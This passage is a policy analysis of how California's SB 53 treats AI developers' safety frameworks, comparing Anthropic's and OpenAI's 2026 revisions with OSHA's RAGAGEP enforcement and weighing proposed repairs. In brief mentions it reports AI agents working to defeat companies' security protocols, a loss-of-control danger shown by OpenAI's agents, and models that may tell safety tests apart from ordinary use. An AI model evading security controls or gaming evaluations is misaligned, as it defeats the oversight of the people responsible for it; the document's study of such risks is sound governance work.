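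SB 53 does not define "material". Replacing "will" with "may" can remove a commitment, yet a company might call the edit a clarification. A sensible test for materiality is whether an edit changes what the company has to do. Enforcers should also compare successive versions, because a company could weaken its framework through a series of small edits.

The 30-day period creates a harder problem. Suppose a company deletes a test from its internal copy of the framework on 1 March, releases a model without running that test on 10 March, and publishes the new version on 31 March. On 10 March, the public version still promised the test. The company could argue that the internal version was already its framework, since SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols, not published ones. No court has decided the point, but the better reading is that the published version binds the company until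 it publishes another. Otherwise a developer could excuse a breach by producing an internal amendment less than 30 days old.

Changing a framework does not excuse earlier violations of it. A developer that skipped a promised test in February and deleted the promise in March still violated the version in force in February.

Developers can also restrict how they change their frameworks, because a framework must cover the criteria for updating it. OpenAI, for example, has promised to show material updates to its boards, so rewriting its framework without telling them would be a breach. A developer could go further and promise not to weaken its framework in the two months before a release, but SB 53 does not require this.

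### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the previous version, it had promised that, whatever its competitors did, it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that unilateral promise in version 3, which separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

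Anthropic argued that it would do little good to stop while less careful competitors continued. It also said that governments had been slow to act, and that the available science was often not enough to determine whether a model had crossed a threshold.

OpenAI made its main change in May, when it designated a new document, the Frontier Governance Framework, as its framework under SB 53. The document's stated purpose was to explain how OpenAI's practices align with regulation. Three months earlier, in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had not denied that the Preparedness Framework was binding.

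| Subject | Earlier document | Later document | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: stopping when safeguards are inadequate | Promised not to train or deploy | No promise to stop regardless of competitors | Weaker |
| Anthropic: future safeguards | Requirements tied to capability levels | Partly a roadmap of public goals, not firm commitments | Vaguer |
| Anthropic: reporting | Reports on particular models | Regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases | Stronger |
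| OpenAI: loss of control | Not a category it assessed | OpenAI estimates severity and probability | Stronger |
| OpenAI: risk ratings | "High" and "Critical" ratings that trigger safeguards | Tiers used "where appropriate and practicable" | Vaguer |

Both companies added promises as well as weakening some. Anthropic's risk reports gave METR much of the material for its reviews, and OpenAI's framework now covers a danger that its own agents demonstrated in July. But the new promises are mostly about assessing and reporting risk, while Anthropic's biggest retreat was on what it would do if the risk was too high.

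Anthropic's stated reasons for changing its voluntary safety framework suggest that the main pressure was competition, not enforcement. SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to justify the change, because the company had designated a separate, thinner document as its framework under the law. Developers can therefore keep their most ambitious promises in a voluntary document and change it freely.

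An attorney general could argue that the company's label does not matter, because a voluntary policy can also consist of documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. This would close the gap, but companies might respond by no longer publishing voluntary policies.

### How OSHA treats employers with stricter rules of their own

Refineries have a similar incentive. The PSM rule requires "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices" (RAGAGEP), which can include a company's own standards. Some companies set internal standards stricter than the published codes, and OSHA had to decide what to do when a company broke its own stricter standards.

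In the memorandum *RAGAGEP in Process Safety Management Enforcement*, Galassi (2015), OSHA's director of enforcement programs, told the agency's officials that an employer that didn't follow its own stricter rules "may be citable" even if it met the published code. Galassi (2016) kept this position in a replacement memorandum of the same title. Suppose a code calls for inspecting a vessel every five years, but a refinery's written procedure requires it every two. If the refinery waits four years, it has met the code, but OSHA can cite it for not following its own procedure. OSHA can also cite a company for not installing a stricter safeguard that its own hazard analysis called for.

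The best argument for this policy is that a stricter standard may be necessary. Galassi noted that a plant's process may have unusual hazards that the published codes do not adequately control. If a refinery sets a two-year inspection interval because its chemicals corrode steel quickly, it cannot safely wait five years just because other refineries can.

The law firm Foley objected that employers who break their own procedure cannot defend themselves by showing that they met a looser standard they could have chosen instead. It advised employers to vet internal procedures thoroughly before adopting them. EHS Daily Advisor's *PSM RAGAGEP* told employers to "be wary" when developing stricter standards and to consider how strict to make them. An AI company's lawyers could easily give the same advice. Such advice is evidence that companies have an incentive to promise less, but it does not establish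 that refineries did so.

OSHA has two ways to limit the damage when a company weakens its own standard. First, a refinery that abandons its stricter standard must still follow accepted engineering practice. Second, OSHA can reject a standard that has become too lax, and both memoranda told its staff to alert the national office if a standard appeared to have become less protective. SB 53, by contrast, does not give California's Attorney General the power to reject a framework because its safeguards are too weak.

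OSHA also distinguishes requirements from recommendations. If an employer breaks a "shall" in the standard it has adopted, OSHA presumes a violation, though the 2016 memorandum adds that the employer can explain its reasons. In 2015 OSHA also presumed a violation if an employer did something its chosen standard said it "should not" do. In 2016 it dropped that presumption and told inspectors to judge whether the employer's approach was good practice. Galassi called the new memorandum a clarification with no substantive change, but employers who had gone against a "should not" would probably have considered the change substantive.

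AI frameworks could use the same distinction. A developer could list what it "will" do separately from what it "aims" to do, and explain publicly whenever it misses an aim. It could then publish ambitious plans without risking a penalty for each one it misses. But the distinction works better for refineries because they have to meet accepted engineering practice however they word their commitments. Without a similar minimum, an AI developer could reword every promise as an aim.

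A minimum also has to be clear enough to enforce. In 2018 the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears challenges to OSHA's citations, sharply reduced the charges and fines in a 2010 case against a BP refinery in Ohio. EHS Today's *Petroleum Refineries* (2018) called the RAGAGEP standard vaguely worded and said the decision had made it less of a threat to refineries. A state rule requiring only "appropriate testing" of AI models could be hard to enforce for the same reason.

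### Possible repairs

A state could set minimum content for frameworks without choosing the safeguards. For example, it could require developers to specify, for every commitment, a trigger, a deadline, a responsible person and the record that will prove compliance. Developers could not then promise only to "consider" testing, though they could still choose a weak test. New York's office might be able to impose this requirement by rule, since the state's law already requires developers to describe their approach "in detail".

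The state could also set substantive requirements, such as a test for biological weapons risk that every developer must finish before its staff use a new model. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no current California law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. The state could start with the best practices that Stelling and colleagues found in existing frameworks, since a company that adopted all of them would have scored far above the median developer.

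A developer might then hesitate to publish a good practice that the state could make compulsory. But its competitors would have to follow the rule too, which could appeal to a company that already follows the practice. The rule would also weaken the argument that acting alone is pointless, which was Anthropic's main reason for its retreat.

If a developer had to publish a weaker commitment 30 days before using it, employees, customers and regulators could object while the old promise still applied. The notice period should not apply to improvements, because a company that discovers a new danger needs to respond at once. Some revisions will be hard to classify, such as replacing an outdated test with a better one that covers fewer models. The safest rule would let the company add the new test immediately but require it to keep running the old one until the notice period ends.

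A ban on changing the framework during a release would apply when developers are most tempted to weaken it. But a literal ban would be impractical, because the largest developers are nearly always preparing a release. OpenAI, for example, released models in June, July and September 2026. Tying each model to the framework in force when its testing began would be more practical. The company could edit its framework at any time, but a weaker version would apply only to later models. A developer could still reinterpret the old wording, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex, so this rule would not always stop developers from avoiding their commitments late in a release.

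Lighter treatment for violations that companies report themselves would make it less risky for them to make specific promises that they might occasionally fail to keep. SB 53 has no such rule, although a judge could treat prompt disclosure as a reason for a lower penalty. The US Environmental Protection Agency offers a more predictable model. Under its audit policy, the agency has since 2000 waived the part of a penalty that reflects a violation's seriousness if the company finds the problem through a regular audit, reports it within 21 days and meets several other conditions. The agency can still recover what the company gained from the violation, and the policy doesn't cover repeat violations or those that cause serious harm.

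A similar policy for AI would suit a lapse like Anthropic's missing filters, provided the company had promised them and reported the gap promptly. It should not cover a developer that skips a test on purpose, releases the model and reports it the next day. Making the company give up its gain would remove most of the advantage of doing this, but the gain from releasing a few weeks early is hard to calculate. Leniency should therefore depend on proof that the breach was a mistake.

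Linking each model to one version of the framework and rewarding self-reporting would both be fairly cheap, and neither would require the state to decide which safeguards work. But a company could still weaken its framework a little every year, and only a minimum standard would limit how far it could go.

### California's November recommendations

A 2025 California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 said the bill took a "very light-touch approach". Governor Newsom now wants to go further. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), he cited apparent attempts to use AI to create biological weapons, and AI agents that had worked to defeat companies' security protocols. The order led to a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the state released on 18 November with advice from four outside experts.

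The Governor of California mainly recommends that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards for all AI developers. He also proposes independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), the standards would cover safety, security and transparency and refer to national and international standards. Under such standards, a developer could weaken its framework only as far as the baseline.

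Mandatory oversight would address a different weakness, which is that an outside reviewer might not see a framework until after the company has changed it, and the company can usually end the review. Under the proposal, the state would license auditors, could revoke their licenses, and would consider assigning them to developers. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. Auditors assigned by the state would have less reason to accept a doubtful explanation for dropping a test.

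The report also recommends that companies prove they can shut down their models, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost reports that the state would use this power when a company refused to contain a dangerous system. The power would not depend on the company's promises, so a developer could not avoid it by rewriting its framework. But it is suited to emergencies and would do little if a company quietly dropped a test.

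Several other proposals would give the state more information:

- developers would report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days;
- they would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which the state could also cap;
- whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.

None of this is law yet. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act quickly, as Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports. But the measures Becerra specifically named, incident reporting and emergency shutdown, would not stop a developer from weakening its framework. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January unless they pass with an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote, so a baseline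 adopted in 2027 might not apply until 2028. Moses also expects binding requirements to face federal opposition.

### The case against fixed standards

The main objection to state standards is that knowledge about AI safety changes quickly, and Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers warn that early rules may entrench ineffective policies. If a state had mandated a safety test two years ago, models might now be able to distinguish it from ordinary use. Every developer would still have to run the test, and a good score would reassure the public without justification.

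In 1992, Amoco successfully defended the vent system at its Texas City refinery by relying on industry standards, which helped an outdated design survive. Some of this risk remains under OSHA's 2016 memorandum. When a standards organisation makes its code more protective, the process safety management (PSM) rule does not automatically require companies to upgrade existing equipment, although they must document that it is safe.

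Standards can also discourage companies from exceeding them. A developer that meets the state's baseline can tell customers it complies with the law, and may see little benefit in promising more. CSIS found that the state proposals that became law were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice. A baseline that also mirrored industry practice might keep developers at today's average.

These objections are much stronger against some rules than others. The best test for biological weapons risk may change by next year, and so may the score that should cause concern. But rules on timing and records should last longer. A developer should finish its promised tests before people start using the model, store its logs where the model cannot alter them, and keep every old version of its framework. The legislature could write those requirements into law now, leave the choice of tests to baseline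 standards, and have California's Department of Technology review those standards every year along with SB 53's definitions.
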